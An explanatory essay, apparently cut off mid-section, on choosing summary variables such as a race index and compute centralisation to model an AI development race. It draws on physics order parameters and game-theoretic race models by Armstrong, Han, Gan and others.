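# Choosing summary variables for an AI development race: race index, compute centralisation and how to test them

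## What order parameters are and what they summarise in an AI race

An AI development race is a competition in which several developers, whether companies or states, try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do, often with less caution than they would show without competition. Anyone who models such a race soon has more numbers than a person can follow. For example, a modeller might track six things about each of ten developers: its compute (the processing power it has for training and running AI systems), the capability of its best system, its stance (how far it puts speed before caution), the effort it spends on safety, its links to other developers, and its funding. That makes sixty numbers for a single day. A forecaster wants to summarise them in two, perhaps one for how hard the developers are racing and one for how concentrated the compute is.

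Whether two numbers can summarise sixty depends on which two are chosen. Physicists call a summary number of this kind an order parameter. The standard example is iron, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet. In hot iron the atoms point in all directions and their effects cancel. Below a certain temperature, neighbouring atoms pull one another into line and the whole bar becomes magnetic. The magnetisation, $m$, is the sum of the atomic magnets divided by the number of atoms. It is zero in the hot phase and nonzero in the cold one, so it separates the two phases without any information about where a particular atom points. Magnetisation doesn't distinguish liquid water from steam, though. Kadanoff (2010) writes in *Theories of Matter* that each phase transition has its own order parameter, and that the candidates range over a huge variety of physical properties. Researchers therefore have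 to find the right one for each transition.

The concept came from the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, and Singh (2014), in *Thermodynamical Phase transitions, the mean-field theories, and the renormalization (semi)group*, credits it with pulling together what had been a scatter of separate theories. Landau's step was to write the free energy of the whole bar (the quantity that a system at fixed temperature minimises) as a function of $m$ alone. Near the critical temperature $T_c$, with no outside magnetic field and leaving out a constant, it is

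$$F(m) = a(T - T_c)\,m^2 + b\,m^4, \qquad a, b > 0.$$

Above $T_c$ both terms are positive and $F$ has a single minimum at $m = 0$. Below $T_c$ the first term turns negative, $m = 0$ becomes a local maximum, and two minima appear at $m = \pm\sqrt{a(T_c - T)/2b}$. The bar ends up in one of them. The model therefore describes all those atoms with one variable, $m$, which settles at a minimum of a function whose shape depends on the temperature.

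The German physicist Hermann Haken extended the idea well beyond magnets, starting with the laser, under the name of synergetics. *Self-organisation of complex dynamical systems* puts the number of active atoms in a laser at more than $10^{18}$, and once enough of them are excited, they begin to emit light at the same frequency and in the same direction. In *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, Haken (2017) uses the everyday example of a swimming pool. A few swimmers can go where they like, but past a certain density they get in one another's way so badly that they start to swim in circles, and any newcomer has to circle too. The swimmers produce the circular motion, which then constrains each of them. Haken calls this constraint the slaving principle.

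Behind slaving lies a difference in speed. A two-variable version of Haken's model appears in *The coordinated development of manufacturing industry and logistics industry*, a study of the Yangtze River Economic Belt:

$$\dot q_1 = -\gamma_1 q_1 - \alpha q_1 q_2, \qquad \dot q_2 = -\gamma_2 q_2 + \beta q_1^2.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $\beta$, but the solution it goes on to use needs a plus.) Suppose $q_2$ settles much faster than $q_1$, which means that $\gamma_2$ is positive and at least ten times the size of $\gamma_1$. Then $q_2$ has always more or less finished adjusting to whatever $q_1$ happens to be, and one may set its rate of change to zero. That gives $q_2 = (\beta/\gamma_2)\,q_1^2$. Substitute this into the first equation and $q_2$ drops out:

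$$\dot q_1 = -\gamma_1 q_1 - \frac{\alpha\beta}{\gamma_2}\,q_1^3.$$

The fast variable still acts on the slow one, but we don't need to track it. If $\alpha\beta$ is positive, the result is Landau's landscape again, with $\gamma_1$ in place of $T - T_c$. In the glossary to Haken (2009), *The Role of Synergetics in Science*, the slaving principle is a theorem about systems close to instability. It does not guarantee that a few variables govern the rest when a system is far from a tipping point.

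### Control parameters and indicators

A control parameter is a condition that comes from outside the modelled system and can push it from one regime to another, such as the temperature an experimenter sets for a piece of iron. In an AI race, the supply of chips or a new law would be a control parameter, as long as the model does not also try to explain where chips and laws come from. If a modeller adds chipmakers as actors, chip supply becomes part of the system. Haken uses the term a bit more broadly, counting the excitement of a concert audience as the control parameter for rhythmic clapping. The distinction between control and order parameters matters for policy because a government can set a control parameter directly, but can shift an order parameter only through how developers respond.

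Haken describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Scott Kelso that illustrates both quantities. Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers in parallel, slowly at first and then faster and faster. At some point the fingers involuntarily switched to a mirror-image movement. Speed is the control parameter, and the order parameter is the relative phase, meaning how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. So an order parameter need not be an average. The average speed of the two fingers keeps rising through the switch, so it doesn't show that the movement has changed. For an AI race, this is a reason to consider relations, such as the gap between the leader and the runner-up, alongside the more obvious averages.

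Some single-number descriptions of AI development summarise how developers affect one another but not where they currently stand. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks when the help that AI systems give to AI research becomes self-amplifying. In his model, $g_{ij}$ measures how much an improvement at developer $j$ raises research productivity at developer $i$, and $\sigma_i$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder for $i$. The ratios $g_{ij}/\sigma_i$ form a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the summary number. When it is above 1, small improvements grow as they circulate (Burtsev proves this for the case without time delays). For example, if each of two developers has a ratio of 0.6 for its own improvements and 0.5 for the other's, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying although neither would be alone. Averaging the two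 developers' own ratios gives 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that improvements die out. The eigenvalue helps in judging whether a disturbance will grow, but it doesn't measure who holds the compute or how hard anyone is currently racing. In that respect it is closer to a control parameter than to an order parameter.

An indicator is any number that moves with the thing of interest or ranks the players in it. *Putting reins on the brain* sets a higher standard for an order parameter, which must clearly index the change of state, as magnetisation does when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Chatham House (2023) describes AI indexes that rank states against one another and that governments use to see their progress in the race. Such a ranking can be accurate without helping to predict what happens next. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is more relevant here because it proposes combining the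 bases, means, scope and degree of AI actors' power in one measure, with a panel of experts settling the details. This composite might turn out to be an order parameter, but nothing in its construction gives a reason to expect that.

### The full state and three demands on a summary

The sixty numbers can go into a list. For developer $i$, write

$$x_i = (c_i,\; k_i,\; s_i,\; e_i,\; l_i,\; f_i)$$

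for its compute, capability, stance, safety effort, links and funding. The full state $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is everything the model tracks about every developer at one moment. Even this is a simplification. Ten developers form 45 pairs, so a model that recorded each tie separately would need 45 entries where the list above has ten.

A summary is a function of the full state, $z = g(X)$, that returns one or a few numbers. Many full states share the same value of $z$. For example, two developers who both have a stance of 0.5 give the same average as a pair in which one goes at full speed (1) and the other holds back completely (0), but those two races would probably go differently. The question for any summary is whether the race's later course depends on the information it discards.

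The summaries of most interest for an AI race are the race index $R$, a weighted average of the developers' stances, and compute centralisation $H$, the sum of the squares of their compute shares. The term "race index" has no settled published definition. It is best treated as a family of averages that differ in their weights, so anyone who quotes a value of $R$ needs to give the weights.

Before a forecaster leans on a summary, it should meet three demands:

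1. Measurability. Someone can calculate it from evidence that actually exists, with an error small enough to tell one regime from another.
2. Closure. Its future depends only on its present value, and not on the details it leaves out.
3. Prediction of the outcome of interest. Full states with the same value of the summary have about the same chance of ending in whatever outcome the forecaster cares about, such as an agreement to slow down before an accident.

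A summary can do well on one of these criteria and still be useless. If no developer ever enters or leaves the race, the number of developers is easy to count and predicts its own future without error, but it carries no information about how the race ends. Poor measurement can also cause a summary to lose closure, so that its current value no longer predicts its future values. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that try to hold to a slower pace together, and whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the arrangement more attractive. Two races with identical public figures today could therefore diverge within months because a firm in one of them has a lead that nobody outside it has seen.

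### How loose the comparison with physics is

Researchers have already applied ideas from physics to AI. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme that uses evolutionary game theory and statistical physics to study AI firms, users and regulators, though they concede that such models struggle to capture the differences between real actors. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) liken the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing or boiling. They present this as an analogy, and comparisons between an AI race and a physical system should also be treated only as analogies.

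An AI race has too few developers to meet one of Haken's criteria for order parameters, which is that a change in one part, or in a minority of parts, has practically no effect on them. Flipping one atom in an iron bar leaves the magnetisation almost exactly the same, but if the largest AI developer changes its mind, any sensible race index changes too. Another of Haken's criteria is that order parameters change slowly while the parts change fast. Compute shares may meet it, since data centres take a long time to build, but a developer can change its stance in one board meeting, and the average of a handful of stances can change with it. A forecaster tracking ten developers should also expect gradual change where the theory predicts a sharp threshold. Strictly speaking, phase transitions occur only in infinite systems, and *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009)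 notes that in a magnet with few sites the magnetisation passes slowly and continuously through zero when an outside field reverses.

Averages have a known weakness even in physics. Landau's theory is a mean-field theory, which replaces each atom's actual neighbours with an average neighbour. Singh points out that all such theories fail at the critical point, where atoms' behaviour becomes correlated over long distances. If anything similar holds for AI developers, their average stance would be least reliable near the change of regime that people most want to detect with it.

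Unlike atoms, developers reason about one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a repeated game. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The Unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but carried a growing risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and players' appetite for it, but the rival's previous move did predict Unsafe choices. In the fullest regression, which covers 338 participants, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607, with the interaction terms at zero). Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. These analyses were exploratory, and volunteers in a short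 game are not AI companies. Still, they suggest a problem with using an average as a summary. When one player has just chosen Safe and the other Unsafe, the average is the same whichever player is ahead, but what happens in the next round may depend on who is ahead.

People can also read the summary and respond to it. Haken reports that many sociologists dislike his term "enslavement" because humans are free in their decisions. A developer's board that sees a published race index rising, for example, is free to slow down or speed up.

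The AI race happens only once, whereas a physicist can repeatedly heat and cool the same bar to see whether its magnetisation behaves the same way each time. Formal tests of closure and prediction therefore have to rely heavily on simulated races, where a modeller can restart from the same full state as often as needed.

### Five developers as a running example

This example illustrates the definitions with invented values that describe no real company. Five developers, A to E, hold all the relevant compute. A compute share can refer to what a developer owns or what it uses, and here each developer uses exactly what it owns. Stances run from 0 (full restraint) to 1 (full speed).

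| Developer | Compute share | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.6 |

Developer A is the largest and also in the greatest hurry, and D, the most cautious, has less than a third of A's compute. The table has ten numbers, while the six-variable list would need thirty. The table would not change if C and D quietly began sharing their research.

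## Deciding which dynamics the summary must preserve

The table misses C and D's secret sharing, and how much that matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. It probably matters little for predicting when some developer first reaches a dangerous capability, because A holds 40% of the compute, is racing hard and will likely get there first anyway. It matters more for predicting who ends up in control, because C and D together hold 27% of the compute and have just replaced B as A's nearest rival. And if all five developers have signed an agreement that forbids such sharing, the forecaster has missed that two of them have already broken it.

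Choosing a summary starts with the question it must help answer. Four questions cover much of what people want to know about an AI race: how long it will take to reach a dangerous capability, how much effort developers will put into safety on the way, whether an agreement to slow down will survive, and who will end up in control.

Formal race models help identify which dynamics a summary must preserve, because a modeller has to write down every variable that drives the model's outcome. If that outcome varies widely with a variable the summary omits, the forecaster should either add the variable or have a reason to expect it to stay roughly constant. This applies even though the models aren't forecasts and some of them give conflicting results.

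### Enmity, information and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition erodes safety, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, uniformly distributed between 0 and $\mu$, and then chooses a safety level $q$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - q$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The enmity $e$ ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

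The parameter $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities run from 0 to 0.5 and a small one if they run from 0 to 10.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same $q$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $qe$ to it, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon qe/\mu$. The cost is an extra risk of $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

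$$q = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{probability of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en},$$

unless $\mu$ is at least $en$, in which case every team chooses total safety.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses $q = c/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams gamble more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and only its lead over the runner-up, $\Delta$, matters. It can afford a safety level of $\Delta/e$. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and compete. Averaging over the random capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. For $\mu = 2$, the paper's formulas work out as follows:

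| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra enmity both raise the risk here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, information can raise it too. For two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from zero to 42% solely because the teams learn how capable everyone is. A forecaster who tracked only the number and size of the teams would miss this increase.

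Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk, though. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 4$, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Average safety is a poor guide to the risk in this model. When two teams at full enmity know only their own capability and $\mu = 2$, the chance of disaster is 33%, not the 50% that their average safety of 0.5 would suggest. The risk is lower because the more capable team always wins and is also the more careful one. A race index for this model would have to give extra weight to the likely winner.

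### How near the finish is, and who is connected to whom

Armstrong and his co-authors let each team choose once, but in a race that lasts for years, developers earn money along the way and copy what works for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race. Two players go through $W$ rounds of development, choosing Safe or Unsafe in each. Safe play has a cost and moves a player forward at speed 1, while unsafe play is free and moves it at speed $v > 1$. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability $p$. An unsafe player may also be found out and lose that round's income. Each round pays a modest benefit $b$, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize $B$.

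The simulated population has 100 players, and successful strategies spread by imitation. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move.

The size of the prize per round compared with the income per round matters most. Han and colleagues set the prize, $B$, at 10,000 and the income per round, $b$, at 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the income. They call this the early regime. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round and players care about their income instead. This is the late regime.

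In the early regime one can ignore the small payments and derive the results in a few lines. Two safe players tie and get $B/2W$ each per round. Two unsafe players also tie, but they finish sooner and may lose everything, so each gets $(1-p)\,vB/2W$. Safe play is therefore better for the group if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth $(1-p)\,vB/W$ per round, and leaves the safe player with nothing. For safe play to spread, it has to earn more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, and that requires

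$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

With $v = 1.5$, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, players choose safe play without any regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off playing safe, but the population drifts to unsafe play. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and gives players a higher average payoff, though that average excludes anyone outside the race.

If all players were unsafe, a race index would equal 1 whether $p$ was 0.2 or 0.6, but the players would gain from a rule against unsafe play only at 0.6. The index could also change abruptly for a reason that measures of compute would miss. At $p = 0.6$, unsafe play dominates the early regime and safe play dominates the late one. If real developers behave similarly, believing the finish is close could be enough to change their behaviour, even if the companies and their chips stay the same. A forecaster who wants to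 predict safety effort therefore needs to estimate how near developers think the prize is.

In that model any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the players on networks, where each competes with and imitates only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most players have few, unsafe play in the early regime fell markedly, and it fell further when a player's neighbours tended to be neighbours of each other. In the late regime, however, unsafe play sometimes rose even where safety was better for the group.

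Some simulations also included players who always chose Safe, placed in the best-connected positions first. In the early regime, a few of these players in the hubs sharply increased safe play among everyone else. In the late regime, a single one in the largest hub (0.1% of the population) made the whole population safe in most runs, even when the group would have gained from more risk.

These results don't apply directly to a handful of AI companies, because five developers can't form anything like a thousand-node scale-free network.

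The effect also depends on the assumption that hubs add up their earnings from every link. When the modellers instead divided each player's earnings by its number of links, the networks behaved much like the grid. Still, two races with the same fraction of cautious developers can go differently depending on which developers are cautious, and a plain average doesn't include that information.

### How much a lead is worth

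The central variable in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead raises a developer's chance of taking the prize. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own compute, which doubles every six months. The lab allocates 5% to safety research, chooses what share goes to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

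Using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is called the decisiveness. When $\kappa$ is zero, the winner is random and a head start doesn't help. When $\kappa$ is very high, the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win.

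A lab slows down until one more month of delay no longer reduces the danger by enough to be worth it. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For each of $N$ racing labs it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The factor $N$ in the first term appears because a lab that speeds up alone adds only one $N$th of the danger that all of them would add together, yet it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The second term is the pull of the prize. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, nobody gains on anybody and the hurdle is just $r$. With three labs, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, a racing lab's hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

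The starting scenario, an 18-month takeoff with a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and chooses $\kappa$ to match. The 75% in the first row below is therefore an input, and the other rows show what happens when one condition changes. The labs are identical, so $H$ is $1/N$.

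| Scenario | $H$ | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 1/3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 1/3 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 1/3 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, a lead earns nothing | 1/3 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 1/3 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 1/3 | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
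| Two labs racing | 1/2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 1/4 or 1/5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

$H$ alone cannot summarise the state of this model, because the probability of catastrophe ranges from 6% to 81% with $H$ fixed at 1/3. Halving the decisiveness of the contest lowers that probability by 26 percentage points, slightly more than removing one of the three labs does, without changing $H$.

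Gan describes the numbers from these scenario calculations as illustrative, and they are sensitive to the inputs. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab's hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the contest explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes the labs choose the assumed 50%. Labs in the model also fix their research share once and never react to a rival's visible lead. But the lesson about $H$ doesn't depend on these numbers, because $\kappa$ and $N$ enter the hurdle separately and either can change without the other.

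The research share tracks risk much better than $H$ does. In the table, a higher share always goes with a higher probability of catastrophe. An average research share works as a race index there because the table holds safety spending fixed and, within each row, gives every lab the same share. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25%, racing labs respond by raising research to 75%, yet the risk is 54%, well below the 75% risk in the first row despite the faster research. Unequal shares also weaken the link between the average and the risk. If one lab slows to 0.06% and its two rivals settle at 35%, the average is about 23% and the risk is 57%, while three labs that all choose 25% face a risk of 66%.

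Speed and safety effort therefore need separate entries. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, but it could reduce the risk if the audits led to more safety work.

The research share has a small effect on timing. Cutting it from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because compute keeps growing and a slower lab reaches each stage with more of it. A forecast of arrival dates has to include how fast compute is growing, which neither $R$ nor $H$ measures.

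### How many firms there are and what each has to spend

Compute shares also leave out the total amount of compute. If every developer's compute doubled, $H$ would not change. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why the amount can matter. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely once a firm reaches AGI.

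In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. More resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of disaster changes sign at the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the model's three authors work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers have enough for both safety and capability work. In that case, a cap on compute could increase the risk of disaster.

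The effective number of developers, $1/H$, is useful here, but a forecaster judging a compute cap also needs the resources per firm and some idea of the critical number. That number is a result of the model, and nobody can observe it directly in the industry.

Gan also finds that more labs mean more risk, but through a different mechanism, because each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. If each lab also adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, labs may choose lower research shares as their number grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one lab to five.

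### Whether restraint can last

An agreement to slow down raises different issues, because its survival depends on what each party could gain by leaving it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that raise their capabilities over time while a safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. The full state consists of the two capabilities and the threshold, but the firms' incentives depend on only two numbers, the distance $D$ by which the leading capability exceeds the threshold and the gap $G$ between leader and follower. Adding the same amount to both capabilities and the threshold multiplies everyone's profits by a constant, so it changes no decision. The two-number summary is therefore exact in this model, and it includes neither an average stance nor a concentration measure.

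Even an exact summary doesn't determine what happens, because the same state and parameters can lead to racing or restraint, depending on what the firms expect of each other. The model has a third quantity, the effective hazard, which expresses the danger of racing from the safety threshold as a single constant rate. Of unconditional racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is low, only restraint is when it is high, and both are in between. In one example, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead that expects its rival to race whatever happens earns 0.3448 (per unit of current profit) by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down first, so it races. If it expects the rival to catch up and then hold the safe pace with it, it does better by slowing down.

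The time it takes to notice a breach also matters most in the middle range. In that range, if the hazard is also below a ceiling, restraint survives as long as the delay between building a model and deploying it stays under some maximum. At low hazards restraint fails however short the delay is, and at high hazards it can survive any delay.

Visibility therefore helps in this model but raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Their teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond later can use the same knowledge to enforce a bargain. Gan adds a case where labs publish all their capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases, however, come with delays and also reach foreign rivals. "Information" is too broad for a single variable,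 so a forecaster should separate knowing how strong a rival is, having the rival's findings, and noticing quickly when it breaks a promise.

Models also differ on whether rivals slow down when one developer does. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the value a lab keeps without winning it, and otherwise they speed up. In the three-lab baseline, the prize is exactly at this threshold. When one lab in that baseline slows all the way to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three slowed.

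Nor is it obvious that fear of a catastrophe supports an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a higher hazard favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, and Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates its reasoning compactly. Let $Z$ be the prize, $f$ the fraction of it that goes to the follower, $p$ the probability that deployment is safe, $M$ the damage if it isn't, and $I$ the leader's cost. The payoffs are

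$$\text{leader: } (1-f)pZ - (1-p)M - I, \qquad \text{follower: } fpZ - (1-p)M.$$

The damage term, which depends on $M$, is the same whether a firm leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better than following whenever the prize $Z > I/\big((1-2f)p\big)$, but it is worth more than nothing only if $Z > \big(I + (1-p)M\big)/\big((1-f)p\big)$. If the prize is between these two values, firms race although they expect to lose by it. The paper calls this range the suicide region. With invented values of $I = 1$, $f = 0.1$, $p = 0.8$ and $M = 10$, the region covers prizes from 1.6 to 4.2. Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to 6.9.

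The disagreement depends on how much danger a developer can remove by holding back alone. In the suicide-region model, holding back removes none, because someone else deploys and the expected damage is the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses holds back the frontier, at least until its rival catches up. Real races probably fall between these cases. Until a forecaster knows where, a rise in developers' fear of catastrophe is weak evidence that they will agree to slow down.

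### Who ends in control, and a table of variables

The last question depends on who is leading, and $H$ discards that information. Swapping the compute of A and B in the five-developer example would leave $H$ unchanged. The size of the lead isn't enough either. In Gan's baseline, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize with probability 55%, and doubling the decisiveness raises that to about 75%. Both figures assume no catastrophe comes first. The prize in this model is commercial leadership, which a government could override, so forecasting political control would need variables the model doesn't have.

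The table below matches each question to the variables that matter for it in these models. It includes the effect of a compute cap because that effect can change sign.

| Question | Variables needed | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| How long until a dangerous capability? | Compute of the leading developers, its growth rate, the share that goes to capability research | Gan; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
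| How much safety effort will developers make? | Decisiveness, enmity, number of developers, what they know of each other's capability, how near they think the prize is, who is connected to whom | Armstrong and colleagues; Han and colleagues; Cimpeanu and colleagues; Gan |
| Will an agreement to slow down survive? | Distance of the frontier above safety, gap between leader and follower, time needed to notice a breach, expectations about rivals, how much danger one developer can remove alone | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*; *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*; Gan |
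| Who ends in control? | Identity of the leader, size of the lead, decisiveness, probability of a catastrophe first | Gan; Armstrong and colleagues |
| Would a compute cap reduce the risk? | Number of firms compared with the critical number, resources per firm | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |

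## Building a race index from developers' stances

Most of the variables in the table above describe the setting of a race, such as how many rivals there are and what a lead is worth. A race index describes how hard the developers are running in that setting. Let $s_i$ be developer $i$'s stance and $w_i$ its weight. Then

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

In the five-developer example, equal weights give $R = 0.62$, and weighting by compute share gives $R = 0.689$. With $n$ developers, the weighted average exceeds the plain average by $n$ times the covariance of weights and stances. That covariance is positive here, mainly because of developer A. Other weights could put $R$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

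Anyone building the index has to decide whose stances count, what evidence to score them from, which weights to use, and whether to combine the scores by averaging them.

### Whose stance counts

The choice of developers can change an average substantially. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies' safety practices from 0 to 4.3. The institute chose the companies based on their rank on a public leaderboard and their investment in frontier systems, and it also wanted to cover North America, Europe and Asia. The nine overall scores average 1.27, while the top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 2.32. An equally weighted race index has the same problem, although it averages stances rather than safety grades, because it would give Mistral, the French company ranked last in the safety index, as much weight as OpenAI.

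A stance belongs to whoever can decide to slow down. In most companies that is the chief executive and the board, so it makes sense to score the company as a whole rather than its safety team. Governments are harder to score. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which implies a stance very close to 1. But governments can also slow development. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026.

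A modeller can treat a government either as an outside condition, with its orders as control parameters, or as a participant with its own stance and weight. Doing both counts the government's influence twice.

### Statements and conduct

Executives' statements are the easiest evidence of a developer's stance to collect, and probably the worst. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Written policies can also be misleading. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

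It helps to score evidence by how much it would burden a developer that had no intention of slowing down. A speech is no burden. A policy with a numerical danger threshold and an outside auditor is more of one, because others can point to a breach, and a delayed release loses revenue. By this standard, most published safety frameworks are weak evidence. Their thresholds are rarely numerical, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. OpenAI's disclosure that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use is a better clue to how it ranks speed and caution.

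Inverting the institute's grades would not measure developers' stances, because a company can improve its grade without slowing down, for example by publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models). Seven reviewers judged the companies on 37 indicators in six domains, with no fixed weights inside a domain, and the overall score is the mean of the domain scores. Mistral scores lowest, at 0.33, partly because it has no published safety framework, but that doesn't make it the fastest racer of the nine. The institute also concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose.

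The individual findings are more useful than the grades. A forecaster can use them to give each developer separate scores for commitments and conduct. A growing gap between the two scores is worth knowing about, and averaging them would hide it.

### Weights from Richardson's arms-race equations

Compute shares make convenient weights, but convenience isn't much of an argument. If the aim is to predict where the race is heading, the weights should reflect how developers affect one another. The simplest model of this kind comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began putting the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. For two countries with armaments $x$ and $y$, the equations are

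$$\dot x = ky - ax + g, \qquad \dot y = lx - by + h.$$

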